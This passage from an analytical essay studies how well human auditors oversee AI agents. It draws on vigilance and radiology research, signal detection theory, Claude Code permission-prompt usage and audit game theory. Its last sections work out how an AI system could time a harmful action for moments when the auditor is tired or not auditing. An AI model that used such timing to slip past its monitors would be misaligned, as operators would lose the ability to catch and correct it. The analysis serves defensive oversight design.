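Norwegian radiologists did detect slightly fewer cancers later in a batch. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, examined 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. In their model, sensitivity (the share of cancers that a radiologist marks as suspicious) fell from 88.6% at the tenth case in a batch to 87.7% at the 60th and 85.9% at the 150th. False positives also fell, from 5.4% at the tenth case to 4.3% at the 150th. Between the tenth and 200th cases, correctly flagged cancers fell by 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings. That is close to the 8% implied by the English estimate, so the two studies may differ less in the size of the effect than in its statistical significance.

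The Norwegian sensitivities are probably too high, because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had caught it. Staff also seem to have sometimes told radiologists about suspicious images, which then came first in the batch. The researchers left the first three positions out of their model, but moving suspicious images forward may still have left fewer cancers later in the batch.

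Results for other medical images are less reassuring. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six experiments. Sensitivity fell by 8 percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans. It didn't fall significantly over 60 bone X-rays or 50 mammograms, and it rose by 15 points over 27 mammograms. In these test sets, 41% to 76% of the images were abnormal. Most of the experiments also used only a few case orders, so some of the change may reflect which cases came late. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI*, which studied a newer kind of scan, readers also tended to become less accurate overall when a batch contained more than 50 scans.

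The CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) suggest that this control over pace, along with self-chosen breaks and a strong motive to find cancer, may keep mammogram readers' performance from declining. They found only four earlier studies of real working conditions, one of which was the Norwegian study. In the other three, wartime radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, a later group of 16 radar operators showed no decline, and airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks did as well as those limited to 20 minutes.

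A permission prompt, like a mammogram, waits for the reviewer, so control over pace can't fully explain the difference between Anthropic's testers and the mammogram readers. Motive may matter more, since a radiologist's task is to find cancer, while a developer is trying to finish software and the prompt interrupts that work. If so, a dedicated auditor's accuracy would follow the mammography results more closely than the Claude Code results.

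### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, helps to explain how reviewers can report less without becoming worse judges. Each item gives the reviewer some strength of evidence that it is harmful. The strength varies from item to item, but is higher on average for harmful items, and the reviewer reports anything above a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, C, is the reporting level, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Lapses are items to which the reviewer pays no attention. If they make up a share λ, then

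q = (1 − λ) × Φ(d′/2 − C),

auditor's false-alarm rate = (1 − λ) × Φ(−d′/2 − C),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This false-alarm rate is the share of reviewed harmless items that the auditor blocks, and is separate from the filter's f.

The table starts with an auditor who catches 90% of harmful items and blocks 10% of harmless ones. Each other row changes one parameter enough to lower accuracy to 0.70.

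| Change | Accuracy (q) | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (d′ = 2.56, C = 0, λ = 0) | 0.90 | 10% |
| Lower sensitivity (d′ = 1.05) | 0.70 | 30% |
| Stricter criterion (C = 0.76) | 0.70 | 2% |
| Lapses (λ = 0.22) | 0.70 | 8% |

All three changes lower accuracy in the game, and here they reduce safety equally. But an auditor with a stricter criterion blocks a fifth as many harmless items as before, while one with lower sensitivity blocks three times as many. Operators could in principle offset a stricter criterion by rewarding auditors for reporting doubtful items, but such rewards would not restore lost sensitivity.

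These formulas (with no lapses), applied to Backmann and colleagues' estimates, give a d′ of 2.83 at the tenth case and 2.81 at the 150th, while C rises from 0.21 to 0.33. Almost all of the Norwegian decline therefore comes from a stricter criterion. The English readers showed the same pattern, with a steady d′ and a rising criterion. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that English readers already recall so many women that a stricter criterion mainly excludes those with minimal signs of cancer. In the simplest version of the theory, though, a shift large enough to explain the fall in English recalls would lower sensitivity from 81%, the figure for the whole screening programme, to roughly 75%, which is within the study's margin of error.

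Anthropic's testers may have become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, more reluctant to reject prompts, or both. Their false-alarm rates early and late in the session would largely show which, but those rates are missing. Suppose that they rejected 3% of harmless prompts early on, as users do in ordinary work. They blocked 17% of dangerous commands at that point, so d′ would be 0.93. Later they blocked only 5%. If they were still rejecting 3% of harmless prompts, d′ had fallen to 0.24 and they could barely tell the two apart. If they were rejecting only 0.5%, d′ hadn't changed and the entire decline came from a stricter criterion.

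Laboratory researchers have argued over the same ambiguity since the 1960s. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that it has been so hard to resolve because people raise hardly any false alarms in most vigilance experiments. A stricter criterion should reduce both detections and false alarms, but false alarms that are already near zero can't fall much further, so the result looks like lost sensitivity.

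Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion, and Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in a different task. In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. People in his first experiment listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Their sensitivity fell only when they heard sounds at the faster rate and had to compare each one with a remembered standard. An auditor who rapidly checks commands against a remembered policy does a somewhat similar task.

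In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in most of them, with an average effect of 0.73 standardised units. Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. They asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they included the names of other creatures as lures, which produced more false alarms. When they compared responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence.

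McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used a method that can separate all three causes. They varied the strength of the signal and compared how 99 young adults responded at the start and end of a visual task. Lapses cause people to miss even the strongest signals, which a modest loss of sensitivity or a slightly stricter criterion would not do. The study found evidence for all three causes. Klein and Feltmate note that when another group applied the method to a larger dataset, it found lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. A stricter criterion is the most consistent finding across these decades of work. Sensitivity can also fall, but its contribution is less certain.

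A reviewer's criterion may become stricter through learning, even without fatigue. In 1978, Craig reviewed 30 published studies and argued that observers start out expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they discover how rare targets are. This would be a serious problem for AI oversight, where an auditor might review thousands of items without encountering a harmful one. Rest wouldn't help much, because the auditor would return with the same expectations. Finding targets more often might help, and planted tests could make that happen.

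### Actions that never reach the auditor

Coverage can also fall over time, even if the auditor remains just as accurate. Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, a standing permission that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. According to Anthropic, 5% of these rules permit any shell command, and another 43% permit whole programming languages, which has much the same effect. Use of allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

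Users have other ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. These figures are shares of people and sessions rather than actions, so they don't give c directly. But when no prompt appears, the user can't catch a harmful command by rejecting it there.

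Coverage also falls as individual users gain experience. Separate usage figures from Anthropic show that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Some of the difference may be due to cautious users giving up on the product. If harmful actions are spread evenly over sessions and users review every action in sessions without automatic approval, coverage falls from 0.8 to below 0.6. If accuracy stays at 0.9, the catch probability falls from 0.72 to less than 0.54, which is below the deterrence threshold of 0.6 in the running example.

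Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often while it works. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, so automatic approval overstates the loss of oversight. How much damage an interruption prevents depends on its timing. Stopping a long sequence of changes halfway may prevent most of the damage, but noticing a deleted database a minute later does not count as a catch in the model.

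Operators can restore coverage much faster than accuracy, because coverage depends largely on settings. When a user switches to the automated check, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules, so commands that would have run without review go to the classifier. Narrower rules still let commands skip the classifier. The broad rules take effect again as soon as the user switches back.

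## Accuracy as a function of workload

Operators can widen coverage by changing a setting, but every extra action that reaches the auditor takes up some of the auditor's time. Suppose they make the flagging rule more sensitive. The rule then picks out more of the harmful actions, so coverage (c) rises. It also picks out more harmless actions, so the false-positive rate (f) rises. Harmful actions are rare, so nearly all the additional items are false positives, and they add to the auditor's load. An auditor with fixed hours now has less time for each item, handles more items between breaks and finds a smaller proportion of them to be harmful. Any of these changes can reduce accuracy (q). The catch probability therefore depends on the flagging rule twice:

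p(f) = c(f) × q(f).

As f rises, c(f) goes up and q(f) goes down, so a more sensitive rule can make p either higher or lower.

### Less time for each item

Suppose that a harmful action contains one telltale detail, and that an auditor who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to find it in each further second of looking. The chance of still having missed it after t minutes then shrinks exponentially, so

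q = 1 − exp(−t/τ),

where τ is the average time that the auditor would need to find the detail with no time limit. Accuracy is 63% after a time τ, 86% after 2τ and 95% after 3τ. According to *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), research on search typically assumes an exponential distribution of this sort, though the assumption isn't always valid.

Take a system that performs 1,000 actions a day and an auditor who has 300 minutes to review them, with τ = 3 minutes. Let coverage be f^0.2, which means that a rule that flags 1% of harmless actions catches 40% of harmful ones, and a rule that flags 20% catches 72%. The auditor receives about 1,000f items and has 0.3/f minutes for each, so

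p(f) = f^0.2 × (1 − exp(−0.1/f)).

The last column of the table gives the catch probability for an auditor whose accuracy stays at 0.95 whatever the load.

| False-positive rate (f) | Items to review | Minutes per item | Coverage | Accuracy | Catch probability | With accuracy fixed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 40 | 7.5 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
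| 0.10 | 100 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The two models lead to opposite policies. If accuracy is fixed, operators who care only about safety should flag everything. If accuracy depends on load, they should flag about 4% of harmless actions, and an auditor who has to look at everything catches only a tenth of the harmful ones. With a deterrence threshold of 0.6, as in the earlier example, an analyst who assumes fixed accuracy would conclude that f = 0.20 deters the system completely. In the load-dependent model, p is 0.29 at that setting and stays below 0.6 at every other.

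With coverage of f^β, p is highest when x = t/τ satisfies x/(eˣ − 1) = β. For β = 0.2, this gives x = 2.66, or eight minutes per item, and an accuracy of 0.93. The equation doesn't include the budget, so operators with more auditor time should flag more items and keep the eight minutes, at least until they are flagging everything. The gains are small because coverage rises slowly with f. Doubling the auditor's time raises p from 0.48 to 0.55, and reaching 0.6 takes about three times the original 300 minutes. With a less discriminating filter, at β = 0.5, the best review time is shorter, at 3.8 minutes, and accuracy is only 0.72.

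A constant chance of success describes random search, in which the searcher may look at the same place twice. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* extends earlier models of factory inspection, which assumed random search, to inspectors who work through an item in order. At the same pace, such an inspector covers the whole item in a time τ, so accuracy is t/τ until it reaches 1. With systematic search, p in the example peaks at 0.63 when f = 0.10 and falls to 0.36 when f = 0.20. The best false-positive rate is more than twice as high as under random search, but extra flags beyond it still lower p.

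The formula can overstate the auditor's accuracy in two ways. It lets accuracy approach 1 given enough time, but most auditors probably have a lower ceiling, which would scale the whole curve down without moving its peak. It also assumes that the auditor uses all the time available. A permission prompt in Claude Code waits until the user answers, yet Anthropic's testers still approved most of the dangerous commands.

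Extra flags do harm here because the auditor divides the time equally among them. An auditor who can see the filter's risk scores could ignore the 160 lowest-ranked of 200 flagged items and get back to a catch probability of 0.48. The best division of the 300 minutes raises this slightly, to 0.53, by giving about 12 minutes to the top-ranked item, progressively less to those below it and none to any item after the 125th. These gains depend on the auditor's willingness to keep searching. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, so an auditor might skim a low-scoring item instead of giving it its allotted time.

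Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a version of this problem in flight decks and control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a human operator, who then checks the data. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that a different threshold works better for the alarm and operator together, and that accounting for the operator's workload could improve the combined system considerably.

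### Patent examiners with less time per case

Patent examination provides unusually good evidence on the effect of time per item, because the US patent office allots examiners a set number of hours per application and reduces the allotment when it promotes them. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and each promotion cuts the allotment by roughly 10–15%.

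When a promotion left US patent examiners less time per application, they searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer rejections for obviousness (which take especially long to prepare) and granted more patents. Time per application falls by about half between pay grades 7 and 14, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that grant rates rise by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after adjusting for years of experience. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so easier cases are unlikely to explain the rise. The additional patents also seem to be worse, since after these promotions inventors who won a US patent were less likely to also win one in Europe or Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application.

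A patent examiner is like an auditor who approves by default, because the law requires a grant unless the examiner can state a reason for refusal. The figures imply that examiners grant about two thirds of applications. If that is the rate before the promotions, rejections fall from about 33% of applications to between 14% and 23%. The exponential formula can account for the smaller fall, to 23%, if accuracy drops from 0.81 to 0.57 when time halves. It can't account for the larger fall, to 14%, because under the formula halving the time never removes more than half of the catches. Besides finding fewer reasons to refuse, hurried examiners may have become more willing to grant.

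Faster review doesn't always lower accuracy so much. The English mammogram readers cut their average time per case from 74 seconds to 55 with no significant change in the cancers they detected. If τ were 15 seconds for that task, the formula would predict a loss of only about two percentage points. The loss depends on how far the time per item exceeds τ, which operators would have to measure for their own auditors.

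*Fatigue in radiology* describes an analysis by Hanna and colleagues of 2.9 million radiology examinations, in which major discrepancies in the readings were more common with higher volumes of work and with longer shifts. Higher volume can raise errors by shortening each reading or by tiring the reader, and this association doesn't separate the two effects.

### Load that accumulates

A heavier workload can reduce accuracy through fatigue as well as by leaving less time per item. People who oversee AI agents report that after many prompts they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls approval fatigue. Turan simulated this fatigue with the reviewer described earlier, whose accuracy declines after the first C items. An AI filter scored 125 hand-labelled actions for risk, and Turan varied the score at which the filter escalated an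 action to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed when the filter escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The misses include the dangerous actions that the filter let through and those that the tired reviewer approved. In a separate analysis, Turan ignored fatigue and counted every escalation of a dangerous action as a success, with the worst misses weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Escalating almost everything then gave the lowest total loss. The reversal matches the one in the 1,000-action example, although here accuracy depends on the number of items already reviewed rather than the minutes available for each.

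Turan says that the optimum below 100% follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The percentages also depend on the test set. Turan chose mostly hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, so most of the actions sent to the reviewer needed review. In a real deployment, nearly all of them would be false positives, and the safest escalation rate would probably be far below 64%. The order of the actions matters too. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, Turan's formula would give misses of 61%, 52% and 36% when the filter escalates everything, so the dangerous actions probably came rather late in the list.

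Reviewers can disagree about which actions are dangerous, so any measured accuracy depends partly on who labeled the actions. Turan had an AI model judge the same actions in the role of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, and the three sets of judgments agreed only moderately.

The simulation is more useful for showing how quickly false positives use up a reviewer's capacity. Turan's filter escalated 88% of harmless actions at one threshold and 26% at a higher one. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 escalations would reach that limit after about 28 harmless actions at the lower threshold and about 96 at the higher one.

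### Audits with a limited budget

When the load rises, some auditors keep giving full reviews and leave the rest of the queue unread, so load reduces coverage instead of accuracy. In the 1,000-action example, an auditor who spends 7.5 minutes per item can review only 40 of the 200 items flagged at f = 0.20. If the auditor picks those 40 at random, p falls to 0.13, compared with 0.29 for an auditor who spends 1.5 minutes on every flagged item. Brief review of every item does better here because, under the exponential formula, the first minutes on an item raise the chance of a catch more than later ones.

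Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) included this kind of limit in an audit game in *Get Your Workload in Order*. They studied the records system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patients' records about 1.8 million times on a working day. Automatic rules raise more than 30,000 alerts about these accesses, far more than the privacy officials can investigate. A team that could investigate 300 alerts would cover about 1% of them.

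In the game, alerts come in several types, each with its own cost to investigate. The auditor chooses an order for investigating the types and a maximum budget for each, and potential violators see this policy before deciding what to do. The chance of detecting a violation of a given type is the expected share of that type's alerts that the auditor investigates before the budget runs out. An investigation always succeeds, so accuracy is constant and workload affects detection only through coverage.

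Investigating alert types in a fixed order is a poor policy in this game. Suppose the auditor can investigate ten alerts a day, and type A produces ten alerts a day and type B produces 40. If the auditor always starts with A, it finds every violation of type A and none of type B. If it starts with A on a random fifth of days and with B on the rest, violations of both types have a 20% chance of detection. If a more sensitive rule then adds 50 false alarms of type B a day, the highest chance the auditor can give both types is halved to 10%, which it achieves by starting with A on a random tenth of days.

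Yan and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the auditor has only one possible order, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their approximations clearly outperformed policies that ignored the violators' response, both on the hospital's data and on a set of credit card applications.

### When load grows faster than capacity

The examples so far hold the number of actions constant, but AI systems can increase their output much faster than organisations can hire people to check it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers institutions that have to review whatever the public submits, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Thorough review is possible only if

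volume × load per item ≤ capacity,

where load per item is the time needed to review one submission to the required depth. If the total load grows by a fraction g each year, while capacity grows each year by a fixed fraction a of its starting value, load overtakes capacity at the time t that solves

(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + at),

where s is the initial ratio of capacity to load. A solution always exists if g is positive and s is above 1, because compound growth eventually exceeds linear growth. With twice the capacity needed at the start (s = 2), 30% annual growth in load and no hiring, the limit arrives after 2.6 years. Hiring that adds a tenth of the original capacity every year delays it only to 3.9 years.

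Naito distinguishes measures that change the level of load or capacity from measures that change the growth rate. With load growing at 30% and capacity constant, doubling capacity adds 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in load adds only 11.4. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the remaining time. Capacity can keep up only if it grows as fast as the load. A human workforce is unlikely to sustain that growth for long, but an automated checker might if its computing budget grows along with the system it reviews.

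The capacity condition is an uncalibrated hypothesis, as Naito says, and the result is simple arithmetic about growth rates. The result also applies to places where anyone can submit work, whereas the operators of an AI system can usually decide how many actions it takes. They can therefore choose whether to exceed review capacity, though competition may tempt them to do so. Naito proposes capping the load that reviewers accept. A cap protects the depth of review, but if demand keeps compounding, the backlog grows without limit unless the institution admits an ever smaller share of submissions.

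Accuracy would fall gradually as load rose, rather than collapse when load passed capacity. In the 1,000-action example, suppose operators start at the best setting and the system's output then doubles. If they leave the flagging rule unchanged, the auditor has four minutes per item instead of eight, and p falls from 0.48 to 0.38. If they halve the false-positive rate to keep eight minutes per item, p falls only to 0.42. Operators therefore need to adjust the flagging rule regularly as the system does more work, even if the rule was right at launch.

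### Rare targets

More false positives also make harmful actions a smaller share of what the auditor sees. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then in the running example about 1.3% of flagged items are harmful at f = 0.04 and only 0.36% at f = 0.20. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that security analysts already have hundreds or thousands of false alarms to evaluate, because often more than 95% of the alarms from network intrusion detection systems are false.

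People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much less willing to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standardised units. Their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The average shift may be too large, because effects were larger in smaller studies, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which 2% to 5% of trials had a target, and very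 little comes from rates below 1%, where most AI auditors would work.

A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to rarity. In signal detection theory, an auditor who minimises the expected cost of errors should raise the criterion by the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, divided by d′. Suppose the earlier auditor, who has d′ = 2.56, catches 90% of harmful items and blocks 10% of harmless ones, has the right balance at f = 0.04. Moving to f = 0.20 makes harmful items 3.6 times rarer relative to harmless ones. The auditor should then raise the criterion by 0.50, which lowers accuracy to 0.78 and the share of harmless items blocked to about 4%. This drop in accuracy is in addition to any caused by having less time.

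In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, searchers who were told after every trial whether they had been right shifted their criterion by almost one standardised unit more than those who received no feedback. In some applied tasks, including one on road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, so searchers learn to expect nothing. Most auditors of AI systems never learn whether an approval was correct, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for them.

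Inattention may be a larger cause than these averages suggest. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 participants on searches in which 10% or 50% of trials had a target, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. Such lapses can look like a change in criterion, because someone who isn't looking reports fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms. If the auditor above ignored 22% of items, an analyst who didn't allow for lapses would calculate a criterion of 0.45 instead of 0 and a d′ of 1.94 instead of 2.56.

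The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including forced delays before answering, video recording of the searcher and live feedback on which parts of the display the searcher hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like a target eliminated the effect, but this method produces a false alarm whenever there is no target. The effect returned when researchers added a second step that asked people to decide whether the chosen item was a target.

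Becker and colleagues had more success with known targets scattered through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that contained a T to a block of 250 ordinary trials raised detection in the ordinary ones, while false alarms stayed rare. But when people searched for two letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. An auditor who regularly sees planted examples of one kind of harmful action may not get much better at spotting another.

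### The cost of keeping auditors attentive

As an AI system's errors become rarer, people also have less incentive to check for them, so it costs more to motivate them to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) state the result formally and extend it in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

Suppose that a share h of reviewed items is harmful, and that operators pay the auditor a reward w for each correct decision. An auditor who approves everything without looking is right on a share 1 − h of items. Careful review raises that to 1 − h(1 − q), so effort improves the auditor's expected pay by only whq per item. In a simple illustration that Yin and colleagues use, the effort needed for accuracy q costs the auditor q²/2. The auditor then chooses q = wh, and operators who want a particular accuracy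 have to pay

w = q/h.

If h falls by a factor of ten, the reward has to rise by a factor of ten. Yin and colleagues prove that, for risk-neutral auditors, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/h under any scheme that is linear in the number of correct decisions. Under more complicated schemes based only on accuracy, expected pay for such auditors must still grow at least logarithmically in 1/h. Checking a random sample of the auditor's decisions doesn't help, since a careless auditor would nearly always pass.

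A more sensitive flagging rule worsens the problem even if the AI system hasn't changed. In the running example, raising f from 0.04 to 0.20 reduces h by a factor of 3.6 and increases the number of items fivefold. To keep the same accuracy by paying for correct decisions, operators would then have to spend about 18 times as much.

The result depends on paying for correct approvals as well as catches. If operators paid only for confirmed catches, the bonus in this model would still be q/h, but auditors would earn it so rarely that the expected cost per item would be q², whatever h is. In practice, however, an auditor with an accuracy of 0.9 at f = 0.20 would review about 300 items for every bonus, and the wait could last for years if the system seldom attempts anything harmful. Yin and colleagues therefore propose a bonus for planted items, which operators can make as frequent as they like.

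Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes how organisations might respond if they don't change what they pay for. They could limit their use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because its mistakes keep people engaged. Bastani and Cachon favour systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check. In the audit game, this amounts to sending the auditor fewer items, with a larger share of them harmful.

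## When the harmful action is timed

Operators who can't review everything have to decide when to review as well as how much. If the auditor's accuracy changes over time, the best schedule depends on what information the AI system has when it picks a time to act.

Suppose a period has T time slots, and the system attempts one harmful action that begins and ends within a single slot. The operators can run m audits, each covering one slot. Let c_t be the probability that they audit slot t, so that the c_t add up to m, and let q_t be the auditor's accuracy in that slot. An action in slot t then has a catch probability of c_t × q_t.

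### What the acting system knows

The system may act at a random moment, perhaps because its opportunity depends on which tasks users happen to send. If the operators audit every slot with the same probability, m/T, the chance of a catch is

(m/T) × the arithmetic mean of accuracy.

A better-informed system knows the schedule and the decay curve, but not which slots the operators will actually draw. This is the usual assumption in security games, which model guards protecting several targets against an attacker. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) describes an attacker who has watched the patrols and worked out how often they visit a target, but can't be sure whether one will be there at a particular hour. Against uniform auditing, such a system acts when the auditor is least accurate, and the chance of a catch falls to

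(m/T) × the minimum accuracy.

The system might also know the auditor's current state, such as how alert the auditor is or whether anyone is reviewing. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies attackers who learn in real time whether certain targets are protected, which most earlier models ruled out. If the system can see which slots the operators are auditing, it waits for an unaudited one, and the catch probability is zero whenever m is less than T. Randomising doesn't help, because once an attacker sees the defender's draw, a randomised defence does only as well as the average of the fixed defences it mixes (*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, 2026). In the audit game, every fixed schedule with a gap has a catch probability of zero against such a system, so the average is zero too.

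### The best schedule against a system that knows it

Uniform auditing gives the most protection when the auditor is fresh, which is no use against a system that can wait. The operators do better to move audits from the fresh slots to the tired ones until every slot has the same catch probability. Let H be the harmonic mean of accuracy, which is T divided by the sum of 1/q_t over all the slots. The schedule

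c_t = (m/T) × H/q_t

uses exactly m audits and gives every slot a catch probability of (m/T) × H. It requires that no c_t exceeds 1.

No schedule can guarantee more. Suppose a schedule guarantees a catch probability of at least v in every slot. Then c_t is at least v/q_t for every t. Summing over all slots gives m ≥ v × T/H, so v is at most (m/T) × H.

The system has a matching strategy, which is to pick slot t with probability H/(T × q_t) and so favour the slots with low accuracy. The chance of a catch is then the sum of c_t × q_t × H/(T × q_t) over all slots. The accuracies cancel, leaving (m/T) × H for any schedule that uses all m audits. The system can therefore limit the chance of a catch to this figure if it knows the decay curve, even if it doesn't know the schedule.

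An exercise in Karlin and Peres's *Game Theory, Alive* (2015) has the same structure. One player moves an item in one of three cars, and the other bombs one car. If the item is in the bombed car, the attack succeeds with probability 3/4, 1/4 or 1/2, depending on the car. Under the harmonic rule, the bomber chooses the cars with probabilities 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11 respectively, and the attack succeeds with probability 3/22 (0.136) wherever the item is. Choosing a car uniformly at random would guarantee a success probability of only 1/12 (0.083).

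The harmonic rule also appears in search games, where a searcher looks through boxes for a hider. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, cite a result by Norris for a hider who can change boxes after every failed search. If each search takes one unit of time, the expected time to find the hider is the sum of 1/q over the boxes. This equals T/H, the expected number of searches when each succeeds with probability H/T.

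The rule is less reliable if the hider has to stay put, because the searcher then learns something from a failed search about where to look next. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives an example with two boxes, with detection probabilities of 1/2 and 15/16, in which choosing each box with probability inversely proportional to its detection probability is not optimal for the hider. The audit game avoids this complication because the harmful action is over within one slot and the auditor gets only one chance to stop it.

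All of this treats an audit as all or nothing. If auditors can divide their effort more finely, the best policy also depends on how the chance of detection changes with effort. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two inspectees. The inspector should spread effort across both if extra effort brings diminishing returns in detection, and concentrate it on one, chosen at random, if the returns are increasing.

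### Auditing half the slots

In the running example, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.554 over 100 slots, with an arithmetic mean of 0.673 and a harmonic mean of 0.660. With 50 audits, the harmonic schedule raises coverage from 0.37 at the start to 0.60 at the end. It differs modestly from uniform auditing, placing about 22 audits in the first half of the period and 28 in the second.

The table shows the chance of catching the action under this schedule and two others. In the third row, the auditor's accuracy is 0.90 until a random moment and 0.50 afterward, with about a 2% chance of the drop in each slot. Averaged over many periods, this auditor's accuracy follows the same decay curve as before.

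| What the system knows | Every slot equally | Harmonic schedule | First 50 slots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it acts at random | 0.336 | 0.330 | 0.376 |
| The schedule and the decay curve | 0.277 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Also whether the auditor has tired yet | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0 |
| Which slots are under audit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under uniform auditing, the catch probability falls from 0.336 to 0.277 if the system can time its action instead of acting at random. The harmonic schedule recovers about nine tenths of that loss. If the system does act at random, the harmonic schedule lowers the catch probability only slightly, from 0.336 to 0.330.

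If the harmful action comes at a random time, however, the operators should put all their audits in the first half of the period, when the auditor is freshest. That schedule would never catch a system that knew about it. Whether operators should move their audits earlier or later can therefore depend on what they assume the system knows.

The harmonic schedule loses its advantage if the system can see when the auditor tires. Some auditors tire early, while coverage is still low, and the system can then act at once. Under uniform auditing, seeing the change doesn't help the system, because it does equally well by waiting for the last slot. To defend against such a system, operators would need to track the auditor's state too and audit more often when it is poor.

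Moving audits later could also change the decay curve. The change is favourable if accuracy depends only on how many audits the auditor has already done. Suppose the auditor's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.554 over 50 audits, however they are spaced. The catch probabilities of all the slots then add up to the same total under every schedule, and a schedule that makes them equal guarantees the full 0.336.

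If fatigue depends on the recent pace of work, extra audits near the end lower the auditor's accuracy. The harmonic schedule has about a fifth more audits in the last slots than uniform auditing. If this heavier load lowered the final accuracy from 0.554 to 0.50, the catch probability in the last slot would be 0.298, and most of the gain over uniform auditing would be lost. At a final accuracy of 0.465, there would be no gain. Operators could avoid this by giving the late audits to a second, rested auditor, who would also be more accurate.

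The harmonic formula holds for up to about 84 audits in this example. At that point the operators are certain to audit the last slot, and the guaranteed catch probability equals the auditor's accuracy there, 0.554. Further audits raise the catch probability only in earlier slots, which a well-timed action avoids, so 84 well-placed audits work as well against it as 100.

### Timing and the deterrence threshold

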